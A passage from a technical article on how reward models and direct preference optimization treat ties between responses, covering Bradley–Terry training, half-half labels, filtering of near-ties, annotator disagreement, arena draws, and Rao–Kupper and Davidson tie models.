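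Real reward models have billions of weights, but a similar argument applies. They are usually transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer turns a text into a list of numbers for each token, and a final layer converts the last token's list into a score. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost surely produce different lists for the last token.

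Nikolaou and colleagues first prove that the distance between two texts' lists is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, which roughly means that it is extremely smooth. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, as a line has zero area in a plane. For any two different texts, some weights produce different lists, so the function can't be zero everywhere, and random initial weights almost surely fall outside the set where it is zero. They then show that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, won't move the weights into that set in any finite number of steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same list.

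The theorem is about lists of numbers, and two different lists can still get the same score, because the final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. But for any two different lists, the weights that make the sums equal form a set of measure zero, so a reward model whose final layer starts with random weights almost surely begins with no ties. Training plausibly creates none either, since the Bradley–Terry loss is also real-analytic, but a proof would have to repeat the last step of the argument for that loss.

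There are a few exceptions. Swapping two tokens that have exactly the same internal representation can't change the score, and neither can a difference that comes after the point where the software cuts off long texts. Nikolaou and colleagues also exclude networks with certain non-smooth components and networks with quantised weights, which are rounded to save memory.

Computers also store every score with limited precision. In one common 16-bit format, numbers just above 5 are about 0.03 apart. Scores of 5.02 and 5.04 both become 5.03125, while 5.01 and 5.02 become 5 and 5.03125, so rounding can tie two scores while separating two that were closer together. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes a related effect inside the network. If two long sequences differ only in their last token, their final representations move closer together as the sequences grow, until limited precision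 makes them identical. These ties come from the hardware and the length of the text, so they aren't evidence that the responses are equally good.

Ties are rare in practice when automatic metrics score translations on a continuous scale. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared human and automatic scores for translations of the same passages. Expert translators, who scored each translation by its errors, tied 42 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the languages, and most of these ties were between two translations with no errors. Two neural networks that predict quality as a decimal number tied only 0.1 to 1.3 per cent of pairs, while metrics with a small set of possible scores tied 40 to 81 per cent. None of these metrics is a reward model for a chatbot, but the two networks resemble one in giving each text a continuous score.

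A neural network can still express ties. If every weight in the final layer is zero, all responses get the same score. Other weights could in principle tie one chosen pair and still rank the rest sensibly, as w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 do in the simple example. But the training loss doesn't favor those exact weights unless a tie fits the data best, and even then training usually stops near the best weights rather than exactly on them.

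### What a tie means for a policy

Developers use the reward model to train a policy, so the effect of a tie also depends on how the policy uses rewards. In the standard method, the policy π tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For each prompt, it maximises

(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

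The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the responses y that the policy produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized.

The best policy is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, we can substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π = π*. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels Z(x) and gives the odds between them:

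π*(A | x)/π*(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x)/π_ref(B | x)] × exp(d/β).

If A and B have equal rewards, then d = 0 and the policy keeps the odds it started with rather than producing both answers equally often. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 3 per cent and B a probability of 1 per cent. The table shows the reward difference that would produce each trained policy when β = 0.1.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds | Reward difference |
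|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 3% | 1% | 3 to 1 | 0 |
| Both probabilities doubled | 6% | 2% | 3 to 1 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities | 4% | 4% | 1 to 1 | −0.11 |
| Only A increased | 9% | 1% | 9 to 1 | 0.11 |

A policy that produces the two responses equally often has therefore learned to favour B. The reference odds mostly reflect how the starting model tends to write. A long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one because the model has to choose many more tokens. Making the two equally probable would require a very large reward for length. Small reward differences can also change the odds substantially. At β = 0.1, the typical chance error of 0.2 after 100 coin flips would multiply the odds by about seven.

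Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same formula to train a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a reward difference. We can therefore treat any policy π as having an implicit reward of β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly, making the winner more probable and the loser less probable relative to the reference.

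Under DPO, two responses are tied when training has multiplied their probabilities by the same factor. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference policy, so every response has an implicit reward of zero and every pair is tied exactly. The first DPO update on a labelled pair raises the winner's implicit reward above the loser's, and it can also break ties between other responses because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. A reward model with a random final layer, by contrast, does not start with every pair tied.

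DPO has the same trouble when a coin flip decides a single comparison. The loss keeps falling as the odds move towards the winner, so the best fit to that comparison makes the loser infinitely less likely than the winner. A larger β reduces how far the odds must move to produce a given reward difference, but it does not limit the difference itself. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with perfect information about judges who pick each response exactly half the time, the ideal DPO policy keeps the reference odds.

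### Half-half labels

One way to include a tie in the training data is to split the vote. Christiano and colleagues let people choose either clip, mark the two as equally good, or answer that they couldn't compare them. A pair that someone marked as equally good got a label that gave each clip half a win. The loss for such a pair is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is lowest when d = 0. Its slope is σ(d) − ½, so it pulls the scores together whichever is ahead. A coin flip produces the same slope on average, but each flip also adds a random push towards one of the responses. The half-half label removes that push, and even a single one has a finite best fit.

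A tie can be labeled as half a win for each response, because the loss needs only the share of a win that each response receives. The Bradley–Terry model still has only two possible outcomes, a win for one response or a win for the other. Knox and colleagues use the same label, and their models also never predict "no preference".

Christiano and colleagues left out the pairs that people couldn't compare, so they treated a possible preferential gap as missing information and didn't train the model to give both clips equal rewards. In some experiments, a program compared the clips by their true game scores and often reported a tie because neither clip contained any scoring. Christiano and colleagues remark that such ties still give the reward model a good deal of information, provided they aren't too common.

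Half-half labels also appear in early work with language models. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, recorded the strength of each preference as a number from −1 to 1. For reward modelling, a score of 0 became a half-half label and any other score became a full win, however weak the preference.

In DPO, a half-half label would have no effect at first, because every pair starts with a reward difference of zero, where the loss for that label has zero slope. The label would begin to matter only after training on other pairs had moved the difference away from zero. It would then pull the policy back towards the reference model's odds between the two responses.

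### Leaving ties out

Many developers have instead removed ties from their data. In Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators rated the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other, with no option for a tie. Meta trained both the reward model and the policy only on pairs with the two stronger ratings. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes sampling several responses to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the most and least preferred for DPO. This needs no explicit rule about ties, but using only the two extremes leaves out most close pairs.

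Some ties arise because the rating scale is too coarse to show a difference between two responses. *HelpSteer2* (2024) built DPO pairs from ratings of individual responses on a five-point scale and discarded a pair if both responses had the same helpfulness score. After rating the two responses, the annotators also compared them directly. Wang and colleagues later released these comparisons and found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

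Wang and colleagues gave annotators no option to call a tie, because they wanted them to commit to a choice and look for small differences. They then averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. Even so, 22 per cent of the samples were near-ties that rounded to zero, and they excluded these as too uncertain to train on. For example, they would exclude a pair if two annotators found one response slightly better and the third found the other slightly better.

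Developers continued to filter pairs in this way in 2025 and 2026. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes using a reward model to select pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differ enough. It also explains that DPO can lower the probability of both responses, because it rewards only the preferred response's advantage over the rejected one. This is more likely when the two texts differ very little. Nearly identical texts are not always equally good, however, since a single wrong digit can make a solution wrong.

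*BEACON* (2025) reports a DPO experiment in which a reward model scored 16 responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a training pair. The experiment excluded a prompt only if all 16 scores were identical. With continuous scores, that should rarely happen unless the responses themselves are identical, so 16 equally good responses would normally still produce a winner and a loser.

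Two pipelines from 2026 removed ties before training. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, using only pairs in which one hypothesis had the higher rating. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four language models answer 100 legal questions, each with six different sets of retrieved passages. Pairing the models' answers to the same question and passages gave 3,600 comparisons. A language model labelled each answer on a few broad criteria, but when the passages lacked the information needed, only whether the answer declined to respond counted. Answers with the same labels tied, and discarding the ties left 1,220 pairs, about a third of the comparisons.

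They then measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the better answer got a strictly higher score. The test data contained no ties either, so this measure could not show whether a model scored one of two equally good answers above the other.

Chen and colleagues tested whether leaving ties out improves DPO. In one set of experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used the reward differences of an earlier DPO model to identify ties. In both translation tasks and the summarisation task, training on clear pairs alone produced the best system. Adding the tied pairs lowered performance at almost every distance from the reference policy and kept the trained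 policy closer to the reference.

This supports leaving near-ties out of ordinary DPO when the aim is to improve task performance. But each tied pair in these experiments was still recorded with a winner, and DPO treated that win like any other. In translation, for example, the winner was the response with the slightly higher score. The results therefore show the harm of recording near-ties as wins, not the effect of labeling two responses as equally good. Discarding the pairs avoids that harm, but it also leaves no data that directly trains the model to give equal responses similar scores, so their scores depend on what the model learned from pairs with a clear winner.

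## Does an even split of votes show indifference?

When judges split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry fit gives both the same reward. But a group can split this way even if none of its judges is indifferent.

### Three groups with the same votes

Suppose three groups of 100 people compare a short explanation of a tax rule with a long one, and each person must pick a winner. In the first group, everyone finds the two equally good and flips a coin. In the second, half strongly prefer short explanations and half strongly prefer long ones. In the third, nobody knows enough about tax to notice that one explanation contains an error, so everyone guesses. If each group splits 50–50, the fitted reward difference is zero for all three. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the groups, because they would all keep splitting about evenly.

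Other questions would get different answers. In the table, A+ is a copy of A with one confusing sentence rewritten.

| Question | Indifferent judges | Divided judges | Uninformed judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A, B or a tie? | 100 ties | 50–50, no ties | mostly ties |
| A+ or B? | 100–0 | 50–50 | 100–0 if they notice the change, 50–50 if not |
| A or B, asked again | same answer half the time | same answer every time | same answer half the time |

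Offering a tie option separates indifferent judges from divided ones. So does slightly improving one answer, as in the small-improvement test, because indifferent judges will then prefer the improved answer. Divided judges will stay split because they care far more about length than about a one-sentence improvement. As a group, they behave like an agent with a preferential gap, although no individual judge has one.

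Uninformed judges are harder to identify, because their answers could match those of indifferent judges in every row. Unlike indifferent judges, though, they will prefer the correct explanation once someone points out the error. A separate "can't compare" answer, like the one Christiano and colleagues offered, would also help to identify them if they realise they can't tell.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices reveal little. In their model, a judge who has no strict preference but is forced to choose picks by a fair coin flip. Three numbers describe each pair of answers. The judges' average lean, μ, runs from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). The variance in lean between judges, τ, measures lasting disagreement. The share of responses that would have been "tie", "can't say" or a refusal without a forced choice is α.

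The chance of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2, so the votes determine μ. They don't determine τ and α, which can take any non-negative values with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². At an even split μ is 0, so any non-negative τ and α that add up to 1 or less fit the votes equally well. If α = 1, every vote is cast despite a tie or some other missing preference. If τ = 1, half the judges always prefer A and half always prefer the other answer. If both are 0, every judge reports a strict preference that changes at random from one occasion to the next.

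Offering a tie option measures α directly, and asking the same judge twice measures τ. τ is twice the gap between how often two different judges disagree and how often one judge changes her answer. In the divided group, different members disagree half the time and no member changes her answer, so the gap is 1/2 and τ is 1. Among the indifferent judges, both rates are 1/2, so τ is 0.

The repeat test assumes that a judge's two answers are independent given her lean. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, a random first choice will look like a lasting preference. The tie option is also limited, because α combines ties with refusals and inability to compare. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

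The method may also need a lot of data. If τ and α each lie at least 0.1 from the cut-offs, guaranteeing 95 per cent confidence in classifying one pair as noise, lasting disagreement or missing preference requires about 61,000 single votes, 15,000 repeated votes and 960 answers with a tie option. This bound is cautious, and the simulations succeeded with far less data. But HelpSteer2 has only three to five judgments per pair, so developers would have to pool many similar pairs or run the test on a small sample.

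### Mixed groups and the Borda count

A reward model's input usually doesn't include who cast each vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that influences the judgments but isn't an input to the model. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average share of the vote against the others. A judge who values two responses equally counts as half a vote for each. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

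At the best fit, each response's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. The predicted total rises with the response's reward, so responses with more wins must have higher rewards. Two responses therefore get equal rewards exactly when their average vote shares are equal, whether or not the vote between those two was even.

Suppose we add a third explanation, C, which is a badly written copy of the short one, A. In the divided group, people who like short explanations rank A first, C second and B last, while those who like long ones rank B first, A second and C last. A and B still split the vote evenly, as do B and C, but everyone prefers A to C. A's average vote share is therefore 75 per cent, B's is 50 and C's is 25. Adding C makes A's fitted reward about 0.76 higher than B's, so the model predicts that A will win 68 per cent of votes against B, although the direct vote is still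 50–50. In the indifferent group, A and B would both beat C every time and would stay tied.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example for DPO. Two groups of equal size judge two responses. One group gives them rewards of 6 and 1, and the other gives them 3 and 9. If votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, they split almost evenly, but the second response gets slightly more, so DPO ranks it higher. Adding a third response that both groups value at 2 reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, though neither group likes the new response best.

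An even vote can also hide a difference in how much people care. If half the judges slightly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the vote is even but B has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Random errors in judgment do less harm. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the fitted scores follow the order of average utilities.

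These results describe an idealised case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that restates the Borda theorem, cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that language models have a vast range of possible outputs, unlike elections with a fixed list of candidates, and that the data change as the model does. Developers also don't compare every pair of responses equally often, so their choice of pairs can affect which responses tie.

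### Learning a spread of rewards

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version, response A's reward follows a normal distribution with mean m_A and standard deviation s_A, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a list of evenly spaced rewards and counts two equal rewards as half a win each.

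They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models weren't given the instruction that applied to each comparison. When the models represented rewards as normal distributions, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variance in rewards for the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data revealed that it mixed two standards.

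The spread could in principle separate disagreement from indifference. Two answers should have equal means in both cases, but their spreads should be small if everyone finds them equally good and large if they divide the judges. The model can't learn these spreads from an even split between the two answers, because when m_A = m_B the formula gives one half for any s_A and s_B. It has to learn them from comparisons with other responses. Inconsistent judging also widens the spreads, so a large spread doesn't prove that people have different tastes.

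The formula also treats the two rewards as independent, which can hide indifference. Suppose a chatbot can refuse a request in either of two wordings. Half the judges like refusals and give both wordings a reward of 1, and half dislike them and give both −1, so every judge is indifferent between the wordings. The model should learn a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each wording, but it would learn the same values if half the judges preferred each one. Those values show that refusals are divisive, but not that the choice of wording doesn't matter.

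Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, partly corrected this by letting the two rewards be correlated. With correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference becomes √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_A s_B). For the two refusals, ρ = 1 would correctly make this zero. They set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, so the correction works only in training, where those labels are available. For a new pair, the model predicts only the means and spreads, so the two refusals would still look like a divisive pair.

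### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often annotators disagree in real preference data, using individual judgments from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie. After excluding cases where everyone reported ties or only slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different responses in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples they read by hand, response length contributed to 38 per cent of disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively. Many of these annotators resemble the divided judges, who care about different things.

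The models they tested often treated such disagreements as clear preferences. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 when most rated both responses the same. On MultiPref, a language model acting as judge named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed on a preference (73 per cent), and it still named one in 43 per cent of the pairs they agreed were tied.

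Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random other pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on preferences, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% |
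| Distributional, independent rewards | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% |
| Distributional, correlated rewards | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% |

A small reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model did not indicate disagreement. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues detected disagreement slightly better than guessing, but its accuracy at predicting preferences fell almost to chance. The correlated version kept its accuracy and detected disagreement somewhat better. These models were small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters, but their scores are too low to treat a large spread as proof of disagreement or a small spread as proof of a tie.

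### Would the same judge answer the same way again?

Each annotator in these datasets judged a pair only once, so a plausible reason for disagreement, such as a taste for short answers, doesn't show that the same person would choose the short answer again. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had judged the same or similar material more than once. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. An indifferent judge would give identical text the same score each time, so these ratings suggest that the person had no settled opinion.

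That case comes from 44 repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. Their evidence on equivalent pairs is more useful for this. They used a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Software found seven pairs of similar requests, and one researcher judged that three of the pairs were the same request in different words.

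An annotator's ratings of two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. Large differences occurred in 24.2 per cent of cases for the reactor pair and 22.2 per cent for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5 per cent for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

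The overall figure is unreliable because it comes from a small number of pairs, and some of the "equivalent" pairs are only loosely equivalent. One of the Goldman Sachs requests asks which degrees senior executives most often hold, while the other asks where the chief executive studied. One of the software requests rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other doesn't, so an annotator could reasonably rate them differently. The 15- and 30-point thresholds are also conventions. A follow-up survey found differences of at least 15 points among about 13 per cent of participants, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests.

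The annotators also rated requests rather than answers, and they rated each one separately. Someone who gives two requests scores of 80 and 45 might call them equally harmful side by side. The results therefore show that separate ratings can produce different scores for nearly equivalent requests, but they don't measure how often people would report a tie in a direct comparison.

The more inconsistent annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so this inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. A group with many unreliable judges may therefore split evenly when reliable judges would not, or the reverse.

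One response is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for rankings of language models by multiplying the rating gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number θ for each annotator. An annotator with θ = 0 picks each model half the time, whatever the gap, and one with a negative θ tends to favour the lower-rated model. But the method estimates θ from how well the annotator's votes match the overall ranking, so someone with a consistent minority taste can get the same low score as someone who guesses.

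### Draws between language models

Liu and colleagues designed their method for arenas, websites where a user sends a query to two anonymous language models and picks the better answer or declares a draw. The arena then updates both models' ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a draw counts as half a win, so it brings the two ratings closer together. Updating the ratings this way treats a draw between two answers as evidence that the models are equally strong.

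Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on about 160,000 battles from three arena datasets, in which 30 to 40 per cent of battles were draws. Using four rating systems, they predicted each battle's result in order, updating the ratings after each one. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted every result, including draws. They report a relative gain in accuracy of 1 to 3 per cent. On one dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8 to 45.1 per cent. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from having fewer updates.

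They also asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' own ratings made little difference, except in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where draws occurred at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly reflect the query.

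Easy questions tend to produce draws. If two models both correctly name the capital of France, their answers are equally good, but we learn almost nothing about whether one model is stronger than the other.

This evidence doesn't show that draws are unrelated to the models' relative strength, however. Even if equal models draw most often, we should expect the draw rate to be nearly flat among models of similar strength. In the Rao–Kupper model, judges report a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. If 36 per cent of battles between equal models are draws, Rao–Kupper predicts 34 per cent when one model wins twice as often as it loses, and 31 per cent when it wins three times as often. These are 0.94 and 0.87 times the rate for equal models, close to what Tang and colleagues found for the widest gaps. Predictions from their ratings were right in only 60 to 70 per cent of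 the battles that had a winner, which suggests that most of the models were fairly close in strength.

Ignoring draws may also help because counting them as half-wins narrows the rating gap between models. Suppose 35 per cent of battles between two models are draws, and one model wins three quarters of the rest. Counting each draw as half a win lowers that model's average score from 0.75 to 0.66, and the fitted rating gap falls from 1.10 to 0.67. If each update stays the same size, a few chance results can then reverse the order of the two models more easily. Ignoring draws would prevent this even if draws carried some information about strength. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in model of draws, gained the least from ignoring them, at 0.5 per cent on average.

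The link between draws and the query is also modest. Multiplying a draw rate of 35 per cent by 1.37 gives 48 per cent, so about half the battles on the easiest queries would still have a winner. Most other levels of difficulty and subjectivity showed no clear effect, and a single language model rated the queries. The results give good reason not to treat a draw as half a win when rating models. But they don't justify discarding draws when training a reward model, which scores individual answers and can learn from a draw that the two answers were about equally good.

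## How can a preference model give ties a probability of their own?

The Bradley–Terry model allows only two results, so a tie must be counted as half a win for each side or discarded. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967 and Roger Davidson in 1970 each extended the model to include a tie as a third possible result. Since 2024, several groups have built these extensions into DPO and reward learning.

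Preference data contain many ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, found that GPT-4 gave both responses the same quality score in 17 per cent of the 383,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. Users declared a tie in 29.4 per cent of a set of conversations from the Chatbot Arena website. One UltraFeedback pair contains two short answers, both correctly saying that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both 8.5, but the version of the dataset that developers use for training still records one as the winner.

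### A threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper had in mind judges whose senses aren't sharp enough to detect a small difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, we can think of a judge as perceiving the reward difference d plus a random error, and picking A whenever the total is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, A wins with probability σ(d). Rao and Kupper add a threshold α. The judge picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. Each response therefore needs a lead of α to have an even chance of winning:

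P(A wins) = σ(d − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − α).

The tie gets whatever probability is left. If we write ν for e^α, the first probability is e^d/(e^d + ν) and the second is 1/(1 + νe^d). Subtracting both from 1 gives

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)e^d / [(e^d + ν)(1 + νe^d)].

When ν = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equal responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is one half when ν = 3. The judge's preferences would form a semiorder with threshold α if there were no random errors, but because of these errors the same judge can call a pair a tie one time and pick a winner the next.

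### Keeping the odds of winning

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom. Chen and colleagues explain that this axiom requires the odds of A beating B to equal the ratio of their strengths, e^d. The Rao–Kupper model does not meet this requirement. At d = 1 and ν = 3, A wins 4.4 times as often as B, whereas the axiom requires about 2.7 times.

Davidson kept the axiom and added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, meaning the square root of their product. The axiom makes the chances of A and B winning proportional to e^d and 1, so the chance of a tie must be proportional to e^(d/2). Calling the constant of proportionality 2ν and making the three probabilities add up to one gives

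P(A wins) = e^d / (e^d + 1 + 2νe^(d/2)) and P(tie) = 2νe^(d/2) / (e^d + 1 + 2νe^(d/2)).

Davidson's ν is a different parameter from Rao and Kupper's. In his model, ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model, and two equal responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν). Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, so they set ν to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1 in Davidson's. The table gives each model's predictions at these values.

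| Reward difference | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley–Terry | 50% | – | 50% |
| 0 | Rao–Kupper | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | Davidson | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | – | 26.9% |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | Bradley–Terry | 95.3% | – | 4.7% |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | Davidson | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

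The two models give the same probabilities when the responses are equal, but the tie probability falls more slowly in Davidson's model as the reward difference grows. With ν = 1, Davidson's formulas simplify so that A wins with probability σ(d/2)² and a tie has probability 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). We would get the same probabilities by asking two independent Bradley–Terry judges, who each perceive half the reward difference, and declaring a tie whenever they disagree.

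### How a tie label moves the scores

The loss for a pair labelled as a tie is −log P(tie), which is lowest at d = 0. Its slope is P(A wins) − P(B wins) in the Rao–Kupper model and half that difference in Davidson's. Training on a tie therefore moves d towards 0, more strongly when the win probabilities are further apart. At d = 1 the slope is 0.37 for Rao–Kupper and 0.12 for Davidson, and at d = 3 it is 0.85 and 0.32. A pair labelled as a win still pushes the winner's score up without limit, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

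In DPO, a tie label works like a label that gives each response a one-half probability of being preferred. If training on other pairs has moved the policy's odds between the two responses away from the reference model's odds, training on the tie pulls them back towards the reference.

Davidson's model is very close to training with half-half labels for ties. With ν = 1, the loss for a win is −2 log σ(d/2), and the loss for a tie is −log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2), minus a constant. Apart from that constant, these are exactly twice the Bradley–Terry losses for a win and for a half-half label, with d/2 in place of d. Since the implicit reward in DPO is proportional to β, halving d is the same as halving β. DPO with Davidson's model and ν = 1 is therefore equivalent to ordinary DPO with half-half labels and half the β. The tie probability changes what the model predicts about judges, but training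 does not require it. The Rao–Kupper loss has no such equivalent.

### Tie-aware DPO

Chen and colleagues believe they were the first to build ties into DPO. They replaced the Bradley–Terry model with each of the two extensions in turn. Ordinary DPO had done worse when they added near-equal pairs to its training data, so they reused that data with those pairs labelled as ties. The table gives the best result for each kind of training, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy in brackets. The translation scores come from BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, and the summary scores are win rates against 256 human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model.

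| Training | Chinese–English translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 (0) | 37.5% (0) |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (11.7) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

The table leaves out one DPO run that scored 67.7 by producing translations three times as long as they should have been. In translation, both tie-aware methods matched DPO on clear pairs while staying less than half as far from the reference policy. In summarisation, the Rao–Kupper version came close to the highest win rate while staying much closer to the reference policy. With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the small differences between methods mean little.

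On French–English translation, all the methods again scored about the same by BLEURT. But one Rao–Kupper policy produced translations 1.5 times as long as the human ones and scored 26.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the human wording, while DPO on clear pairs scored 38.8 at about the same distance from the reference policy. BLEURT had also selected the training pairs, so the strongest evidence that tie-aware training avoids the loss in performance comes from the same metric that supplied the labels.

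These ties came from BLEURT or an earlier DPO model, not from human judgments. Chen and colleagues checked the ties between summaries by swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair. Ordinary DPO then won 60.9 per cent of comparisons instead of 58.6 per cent, so the record of which summary won had carried no useful information in these pairs. At the same β, the two tie-aware methods won 68.0 and 68.8 per cent.

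They also measured reward differences on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of new translations. After DPO on clear pairs, the differences on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the policy strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. Rao–Kupper training reduced this standard deviation to 1.3. The average difference on clear pairs fell by a much smaller factor, from 8.2 to 2.9.

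Each new pair was counted as a win or a tie according to which result the model gave the highest probability. With ν = 3, the Rao–Kupper rule predicts a tie whenever the reward difference is below about 0.85. The rule correctly classified 87.1 per cent of clear pairs but only 33.1 per cent of ties when applied to DPO trained on clear pairs. With the Rao–Kupper policy, accuracy on ties rose to 71.7 per cent, while accuracy on clear pairs fell to 74.5 per cent.

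### Does ignoring ties distort the rewards?

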